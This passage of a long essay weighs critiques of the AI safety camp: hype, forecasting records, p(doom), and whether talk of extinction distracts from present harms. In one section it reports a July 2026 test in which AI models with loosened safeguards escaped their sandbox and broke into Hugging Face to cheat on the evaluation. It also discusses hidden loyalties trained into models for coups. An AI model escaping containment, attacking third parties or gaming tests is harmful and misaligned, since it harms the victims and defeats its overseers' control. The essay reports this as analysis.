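| Alignment training: teaching a model to behave as intended | 18% |
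| Control, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risks | 1.3% |

Silva finds the last figure surprisingly low for a field justified by the threat of catastrophe. It probably understates the field's interest in catastrophe, because the language model gave each paper only one main topic, and a paper on interpretability may well be an attempt to detect a deceptive AI. About a quarter of the papers bear directly on alignment or control, counting those on control, scheming, alignment training, the theory of agents, and the supervision of models with more knowledge than their supervisors. So the stereotype is more accurate about where these researchers look for danger than about how often they discuss extinction.

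The result depends heavily on the categories. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in papers from leading AI conferences and found that false information and discrimination were the main topics of safety research, whereas Silva had classed most work on discrimination as ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard wanted to draw attention to neglected harms, and they found only ten papers, out of about 18,000 in 2025, on threats to people's thinking and mental health. Two were about addiction to AI and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities through relying on AI. But they did not count papers on loss of control, so their figures don't measure how much attention it gets.

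*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) drew more directly on the safety camp's own work, because it added preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. It compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. Catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, and life after AGI came up almost entirely in the safety papers, and facial recognition and people's ability to challenge automated decisions almost entirely in the ethics papers. Yet researchers in both fields studied how to explain what models do, how benchmarks mislead, how people misuse AI, how weakly governments oversee it, and how to teach it human values.

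Using another language model, they classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged" from the other field. Someone writing about the circuits inside a neural network may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination, so disengagement isn't necessarily a snub. Open hostility was rare, with only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers rejecting the other field's whole approach. The difference gives a little support to Häggström's complaint that the hostility comes mostly from the ethics side.

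### Dangers that need no rogue machine

The research does look technical. Almost 94 per cent of Silva's safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1 per cent studied people. Only 28 papers were mainly about governance, strategy or the welfare of AI systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. It found that technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than other researchers did and to collaborate less across disciplines. But several of the technical researchers interviewed were unhappy with this and complained that their colleagues reduce complicated harms to a single score.

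We should expect papers at machine-learning conferences to be technical, whatever their authors think about politics. A proposal for an AI treaty would appear elsewhere. MIRI's leaders want such a treaty because they don't expect engineers to solve the safety problem in time.

Some people in the camp also think humanity could lose control of its future even if engineers solved the alignment problem. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four colleagues made the case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so neither can ignore people's interests for long. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, much as the rulers of some oil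 states can neglect theirs.

This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. People have often used their votes to correct an economy that was failing them, and used strikes and money to resist a bad government. On this account, they would lose their political and economic power at the same time. Eventually they might be unable to get even what they need to live, although every AI system had done just what its operator asked.

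In a healthy democracy, it seems possible that people would ask obedient AI systems for advice, see the danger coming, and vote to share out the wealth while their votes still counted. But a warning won't help much if every country is afraid to slow down alone, and the owners of the AI systems might get better advice than everyone else.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another slow route to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She uses "decisive" for the familiar story in which a superintelligent AI overpowers humanity in one abrupt event, and "accumulative" for a risk that builds up from smaller harms. In the accumulative case, manipulation destroys trust, surveillance weakens opposition, and cyberattacks and job losses leave economies fragile, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. This resembles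 the path that Müller and Spielkamp accused longtermists of neglecting.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a researcher who works on surveillance or misinformation may also be helping to prevent an existential catastrophe. The hardest step to defend is the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Many states have collapsed after years of propaganda and economic crisis, and people have usually rebuilt them. A collapse would be existential only if nobody could recover from it, perhaps because it was global or because an AI-assisted dictatorship followed.

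In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how such a dictatorship could begin. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. A leader could openly have AI systems built to be loyal to him, or someone at an AI company could secretly train loyalty to himself into a model that the army later bought. Engineers could test for hidden loyalties, but somebody would also have to decide who may command military AI and who checks their orders. Better methods for controlling AI would increase the danger if the person using them wanted to seize power.

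Ethics researchers, such as those at DAIR, have also long worried about concentrated power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on the judgements of more than 270 experts and includes a comment that centralised power is hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone".

Some of these arguments are better evidence about the safety camp than others. Kasirzadeh wants the field to pay less attention to extinction by superintelligence, so her views are weak evidence of what a typical member thinks. Kulveit and Krueger both work on alignment, and Krueger proposed the format of the 2023 statement on extinction. Their paper fits the stereotype that the camp worries about existential catastrophe, but contradicts the claim that it sees only an engineering problem.

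### What researchers do and why they do it

A count of papers measures what researchers work on, but the stereotype is mostly about what they fear and believe. Two people could run the same interpretability experiment and write identical abstracts, even if one hopes to catch an AI that is hiding its goals and the other wants doctors to be able to check a diagnosis.

A researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone can't experiment on one yet. She can study how today's chatbots get around their safety training, and her paper may never mention extinction. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest other reasons why researchers' topics may not match the dangers that matter most. Companies have to obey regulators and please customers. Researchers prefer to study harms that are easy to detect and problems they can solve quickly, and academics often follow the industry's lead. Chalkidis and Søgaard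 admit that this list is based largely on their own impressions, but the incentives they describe are familiar from other fields.

Whittaker and Sankar object to what the camp thinks matters most, so the 383 papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review don't rebut their objections. Evidence about those priorities has to come from what the camp's members say, how they vote and spend, and perhaps which movements they belong to. The papers do refute the idea that AI safety research consists of speculation about doom. Kasirzadeh worries that practical lawmakers will mistake safeguards for science fiction. If they cut money for "AI safety" because they disliked talk of extinction, they would mostly be cutting work on making AI reliable, secure and easier to understand.

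## Whether the warnings are hype

One of the most common complaints about the AI safety camp is that its warnings are hype, and lawmakers who mistake AI safety for science fiction are repeating it. The complaint combines three claims: that the camp overrates what AI can do, that it assigns probabilities to catastrophe without any basis, and that its warnings work as advertising for the companies that build AI. Any of these could be true even if the others were false. For example, a company could profit from an accurate warning, and someone could judge AI's abilities well but have no basis for his p(doom).

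### Boosters and doomers

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and spreads it. The critic accepts a company's exaggerated account of its product, then complains about the dangers such a product would pose. Belshaw, who discusses the term in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, came across the idea through the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to Meta's investors. Zuckerberg wants them to believe that Meta can make people buy almost anything, and a critic who warns that Meta controls our minds gives investors the same message.

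Bender and Hanna accuse the safety camp of hype. They wrote *The AI Con* (2025) in late 2024, at what felt to them like the height of a bubble. On the book's jacket, the answer to whether computers are about to become better than people at everything is "definitely not". On the KQED podcast, Bender said that boosters and doomers both think AI is real, imminent and inevitable, but boosters expect it to solve all our problems and doomers expect it to kill us all. She called this the same position "with just a different twist at the end".

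Both groups, including Andreessen and Yudkowsky, expect AI to become enormously powerful. An oil company and a climate scientist also agree that there is a lot of oil in the ground, but that doesn't make the scientist's warnings an advertisement for oil. Criti-hype is a fault only if the hype is false, so the charge depends on what AI can do. Much of the camp also doesn't consider superintelligence "inevitable". Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty against it because they think governments could still prevent it.

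Bender has a related complaint about "citations to the future", in which people excuse an AI system's faults by describing what later versions will do. Someone whose new car gets 35 miles to the gallon isn't consoled by hearing that a later model will get 50. Judging a system only by what it does now makes sense when buying software, but not when assessing danger, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the harm.

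Vinsel criticises some progressive academics as well as doomers. According to the National Education Policy Center's summary of his 2024 essay *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objects that these academics denounce technology's harms in public but spend their research time on whatever new technology is getting the most hype, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

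We can test whether people overrate AI by comparing their dated predictions with what happened. The largest collection of these predictions comes from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the tournament's results in 2023. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events over short periods.

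The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of them concerned benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. This is how likely each group had thought the actual results were:

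| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters underestimated AI but were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to be capturing at least 30 times as much by 2024 as they were, and they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it is.

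*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters guessed too low. The researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

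Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, brings the account up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he has a stake in the answer, but most of his comparisons use published scores and he is hard on himself. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. He was more optimistic than most of the panel he forecast with. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

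AI also improved at software tasks faster than expected. METR measures the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, by how long they would take a skilled person. Most of Todd's fellow forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

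Forecasters underestimated AI most in research mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw such progress. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

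The safety camp's best-known forecast was too fast. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence within about two and a half years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the things that could be measured had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 per cent in July. They had overestimated how quickly AI would improve at fixing bugs in real programs, but slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

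Prominent people in the industry have made worse predictions. By September, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as missed. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code. The site picks the loudest claims, which are unlikely to be the most careful. Todd's fuller comparison suggests that AI company leaders were usually early rather than wrong, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

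When the open letters came out in 2023, critics were calling language models "spicy autocorrect", a phrase that Bristow and colleagues list among the safety camp's grievances. The phrase still describes part of how the models work, because they produce text by predicting what comes next. But critics used it to suggest that such a system could never do much, and they have lost that argument, because one has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

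### The July 2026 incident

Many critics also doubted that language models could act on their own. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models did, to the company's embarrassment. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems. For the test, it loosened their safeguards, told them to pursue "advanced exploitation", and ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet.

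OpenAI's models found a flaw in another company's software, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to find secret information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged the following Tuesday that its models were responsible. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, who wrote, "It's quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!"

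Bender would want any account of this to mention the people involved, and she would be right. OpenAI employees designed the test, loosened the safeguards and wrote the instructions, and the company is responsible for the result. But none of the employees chose Hugging Face as a target, so an accurate account also has to include the models' own actions.

The incident is strong evidence about abilities and weaker evidence about goals. It shows that AI agents can carry out a long attack against a real company. It also fits Bengio's comparison with lawyers looking for loopholes, since the models did what they were asked in a way that nobody wanted. However, they had been told to hack, and their goal was only to get a good score. Extinction would require more than this, such as an AI that people can't stop once they have noticed it.

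If forecasts of rapid AI progress are right, it is harder to reject the premise that AI can exceed human abilities, and there is less time to correct mistakes. But rapid progress is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable AI would have bad goals, or whether it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

### Fast progress without the conclusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the most influential people who accept that AI is progressing but reject the alarm about it. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. It takes time for a new method to become a useful product, then for people to adopt it, and then for whole organisations to change how they work.

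At that point Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and rejected the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so rapidly that nobody can keep up. They expected people to stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They gave no probabilities, but said they were describing what they thought was the median outcome. A few months later, they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable.

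Their position has since moved. In a July 2026 talk to a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as AI that improves itself. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early signs of such self-improvement.

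The quadrant in the title comes from a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and ignore the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues observe, with some surprise, that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, which is why those critics see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Other people take the bottlenecks seriously but want to fit AI into institutions exactly as they are. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

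Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An AI company might promise that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might reply that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic and then ask how to make trials faster. They treat the alignment of AI models as only one defence among many, and want much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

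The observation that critics and company chiefs share a premise resembles Bender's remark about boosters and doomers, but Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that the premise is hype. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, though they doubt that abilities alone decide what happens.

There is good evidence that AI's abilities and effects are still limited. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output, as most forecasters expected. Business Standard's August 2026 column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which only 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. The columnist concludes that AI has "under-arrived". Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as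 proofs and programs, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers without close supervision, expert reviewers rejected the results.

But bottlenecks don't slow everything equally. A new drug has to pass trials before anyone can sell it, but hackers don't need permission, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt them. Self-improvement would begin with AI companies using their own models to do research, which they can do long before most other employers have adapted their jobs to AI.

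Resilience is a partial answer. Hugging Face caught and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, the kind of defence that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. They and MIRI disagree most about whether such defences would hold against a far more capable attacker. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests with newer models, so we should learn fairly soon whether the gap they describe is closing.

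### What a p(doom) of 10 per cent means

In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a meeting on AI by asking everyone for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". Bender and Hanna report in *The AI Con* that the estimates of doom ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. They think the notation makes a guess look like a measurement, and that the estimates are "based in fantasy rather than data". Bristow and colleagues mention calls from inside the safety camp to stop talking about p(doom), because people across the spectrum find it subjective, alarmist and unscientific.

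A p(doom) of 10 per cent can only express a degree of belief. Someone who holds it should find extinction about as surprising as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. We can check a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of the days she gave that forecast, but we have no record of other civilisations building superintelligence against which to check a p(doom).

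The figure also means little without a deadline. A risk of 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which would add up to 54 per cent by 2100 if the yearly risk stayed the same, though hardly anyone expects it to. The figure also depends on the definition of doom, since some people count a permanent dictatorship or the loss of human control, and others count only deaths.

We also can't find out who was right by waiting. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to compare the forecasts, and if it does, we will learn little. Suppose Ana puts the risk of human extinction over the next decade at 10 per cent, Ben puts it at 1 per cent, and we trust them equally. Ana then gives survival a 90 per cent chance and Ben gives it 99, so if humanity survives the decade, we should trust Ben only slightly more than Ana, by about 52 to 48.

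In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high. Domain experts had also given the actual AI results more than twice the probability that superforecasters had. Doing better on questions that have been answered may not make the experts the better guide to extinction.

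The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. The test was weak, because it covered only 38 questions and many had nothing to do with AI. Still, nobody can claim that good forecasters have turned out to be optimists or pessimists about extinction. The results do justify less deference to the figure of 0.38 per cent, since it came from people who had thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 nearly impossible.

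Despite these faults, giving a rough number can be more honest than using a word. "Unlikely" might mean 30 per cent to one person and one in a million to another, and a government would respond very differently to each. Someone who says that AI will "definitely not" surpass us is also claiming a probability, one near zero, and needs to justify it just as much as Hubinger needs to justify his.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where people's reasons diverge in conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured hundreds of scientists, executives and writers since 2018. Several language models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and looked for the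 underlying points on which the two conflicted.

| Type of premise | Share of underlying disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

One of their examples compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence forever. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they mostly agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks that many good AI systems would keep a bad one in check. Yampolskiy thinks the usual pattern of attack and defence doesn't apply, because a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

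People disagree about AI more over cause and effect than over forecasts, though forecasts also cause a great deal of disagreement. Two people can expect equally capable AI and still disagree about whether anyone could contain it, as Kapoor and Yudkowsky might. This fits only partly with Zvi Mowshowitz's view, in *The Three AI Pills*, that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities.

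The study also counts against the idea that the dispute is mainly about values, although less strongly. Fridman's podcast favours scientific and technological arguments, so it may miss conflicts like the one between Whittaker and Hinton over whose harms count. Koçak and colleagues also analysed what people said, which may differ from what motivated them. But they point out that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued with one another for months, also traced the disagreement mostly to forecasts and causes. Those experts hardly converged, so identifying the source of a disagreement doesn't mean it will soon be resolved.

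### Whether fear sells

A company gains in several ways when people discuss whether its product might end the world. Bristow and colleagues list the main ones:

- The product sounds powerful and sophisticated.
- Talented people want to work on something so important.
- Investors expect large returns, and governments fear falling behind.
- Executives become the experts whom lawmakers consult, and they can support rules for imaginary machines while avoiding rules for the ones they sell.
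- Lawsuits over copyright and questions about surveillance get less attention.

Some of these benefits depend on regulatory capture, but most need no new law. The press gains too, because doom attracts readers and people tend to think pessimists are clever. Bristow and colleagues conclude that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to, so the charge of hype doesn't require anyone to be lying.

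The history of the field gives some support to the charge of hype, since Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But companies did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, as a cruder version of the charge claims. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers in 2009, before any company had a chatbot worth selling.

Companies can also turn a failure into a boast. When OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it described an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". A company in another industry would be unlikely to praise the power of something it had failed to control. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion days earlier and already suspected that a leading lab was behind it.

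Danger helps sell a product only when the buyer expects to control it. An army may pay more for a missile because it is deadly, but not because it sometimes turns back toward the people who fired it. Warnings that AI could design weapons or break into networks do suggest a valuable product. But the safety camp's central warning is that nobody knows how to control the product, which is a defect. Customers could still notice only the power and ignore the defect, but a company that just wanted its product to sound powerful would not need to mention the defect at all.

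The warnings can also hurt AI companies. If the pause letter of 2023 had succeeded, OpenAI would have had to stop training better models for six months. Politicians who believe the warnings have proposed banning superintelligence, which would stop the leading companies from carrying out their plans. Hubinger gave his warning while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a senior employee saying that the company's product may kill people rarely helps a share offering.

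The people who bear these costs are not the ones who benefit. The head of an AI company can warn about extinction while raising money. An employee such as Coxon, who resigned to speak, gives up a salary and perhaps shares. Campaigners who want AI development to stop have no product to promote. Hanna overlooks this difference when she says on the KQED podcast that the people who boost AI and the people who fear it are often the same. Her example is Kokotajlo, lead author on *AI 2027*, who she says works at OpenAI. He had left the company in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.

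Bender and Hanna have a better argument about conduct. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they write that people who cared about humanity's future would be trying to cut carbon emissions, but "what we see is a mad dash towards ever-larger models", which use more and more energy. This is a reasonable criticism of a company that warns of extinction while it builds the next model, but not of someone who has been asking the company to stop.

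According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in AI ethics would like the safety camp to admit that talk of existential risk benefits AI companies, whether or not the risk is real. The camp could admit this without giving up any of its beliefs. It is harder to say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because everyone in the dispute has argued from examples and nobody has measured the effect.

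Researchers could test whether the warnings work as advertising by showing investors, customers and job applicants the same description of an AI company, with either a claim that its models are powerful or a warning that it may lose control of them. If the warning attracted more money and more applicants than the claim did, the charge that the warnings are advertising would be much stronger. If it put people off, the companies would be losing money and applicants by issuing warnings. Changes in share prices after prominent warnings would provide a similar test in real markets, though other news on the same day would make the result harder to interpret.

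An experiment like this would show the effect of the warnings but not the intention behind them. We would need internal documents for that, of the kind that lawsuits sometimes make public. A marketing department's plans to publicise extinction risk before a round of fundraising would be strong evidence of hype. Messages in which executives worried about the same risk in private, or asked their staff to talk about it less, would be evidence against it.

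## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

According to the distraction claim, people talk so much about extinction that they do less about the harm AI already causes. This could be true even if the warnings about extinction are sincere and accurate. Whittaker, the DAIR researchers and the editors of Nature all made this complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, quotes their demand that people "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

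Within days of Coxon's resignation, critics again complained that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that a constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), made the same point about job losses and environmental damage.

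The claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is true only if people would do more about harms such as biased hiring software if they heard less about extinction. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention doesn't establish this, because that attention might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. The talk could divert public concern, news coverage, money and talent, or lawmakers' time. The competition is more direct for lawmakers' time than for public concern, because people can worry about two dangers at once, while a committee can't hold two hearings at the same time.

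The word "distraction" also assumes that extinction is the less important subject. People in an office with a leaking roof wouldn't object to a fire alarm drawing their attention from the leak if there really was a fire.

### Public concern

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for evidence because both sides were asserting their views without any. He compared Google searches before and after that spring, when the two open letters appeared. People searched for most leading AI ethics researchers and organisations at least as often afterwards. He also tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally, but most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to slightly reduce searches about copyright and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against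 biased AI.

Grunewald called this weak evidence, since other events could have affected the searches and most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on his analysis to conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. Neither source is neutral. Grunewald places himself closer to the safety camp, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

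Experiments can give better evidence, because the researchers decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

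Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either five headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

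This is how reading about extinction changed the average ratings:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

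Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only the effects of +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 were statistically significant. So the headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, and in one experiment also made them think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

The fall of 0.42 in May could be a sign of distraction, because someone who has just read about the end of the world may find a biased algorithm less serious. After the correction, it narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. But the fall disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in June. The June result deserves more weight because they asked more people, and each person rated every statement rather than just one.

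In June, participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both about the same. Few people can think human extinction would matter no more than job losses, so some participants may have been rating how seriously they took the idea of extinction.

Responding to the results, Arvind Narayanan admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Gilardi drew a modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

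The experiments tested how five headlines affected people's answers immediately afterwards, not the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to turn down one applicant to fund another, and a legislator has to choose which bill to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves questions about funding, expertise and regulation open.

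### When people have to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about AI, to learn which would move someone to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. The 18 messages were split evenly among six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

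Among the themes, jobs did best and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24. If people pass over existential risk when they have to choose, it is unlikely to be distracting them from the other themes.

With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can greatly lower the average. Mental health scored much lower because of one line about an AI therapist. Calling a message compelling is also easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. But Trippenbach and colleagues had no reason to want the messages about extinction to score badly, since they work on campaigns about AI risk and consider extinction a real danger.

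They also update Grunewald's search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

If talk of extinction displaces other worries, it should have done so in September 2026, which was a much bigger test than five headlines. According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, Coxon's post had more than 170 million views about a week after he resigned. The gossip site TMZ was asking Matt Damon about human extinction.

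A survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), still found wide concern about jobs. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans which dangers they thought carried a high risk as AI grows. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

| Danger | Share who see a high risk |
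|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

About two-thirds also opposed building new data centres, which Lennard feared the talk of apocalypse would make people ignore.

These polls can't rule out a small distraction effect, because the pollsters didn't ask the same question just before and just after Coxon's post. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. The June figure is higher than October's 65 per cent, but Pew asked what people expected over 20 years, not whether the risk was high.

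Question wording also greatly affects poll results on extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, more than twice the share who called extinction a high risk. Even so, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

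The same people also seem to worry about both extinction and inequality. In October, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of inequality. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed. If fear of extinction displaced concern about inequality, we would expect the group more worried about extinction to be less worried about inequality. However, a general dislike of AI could explain both worries.

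### News coverage

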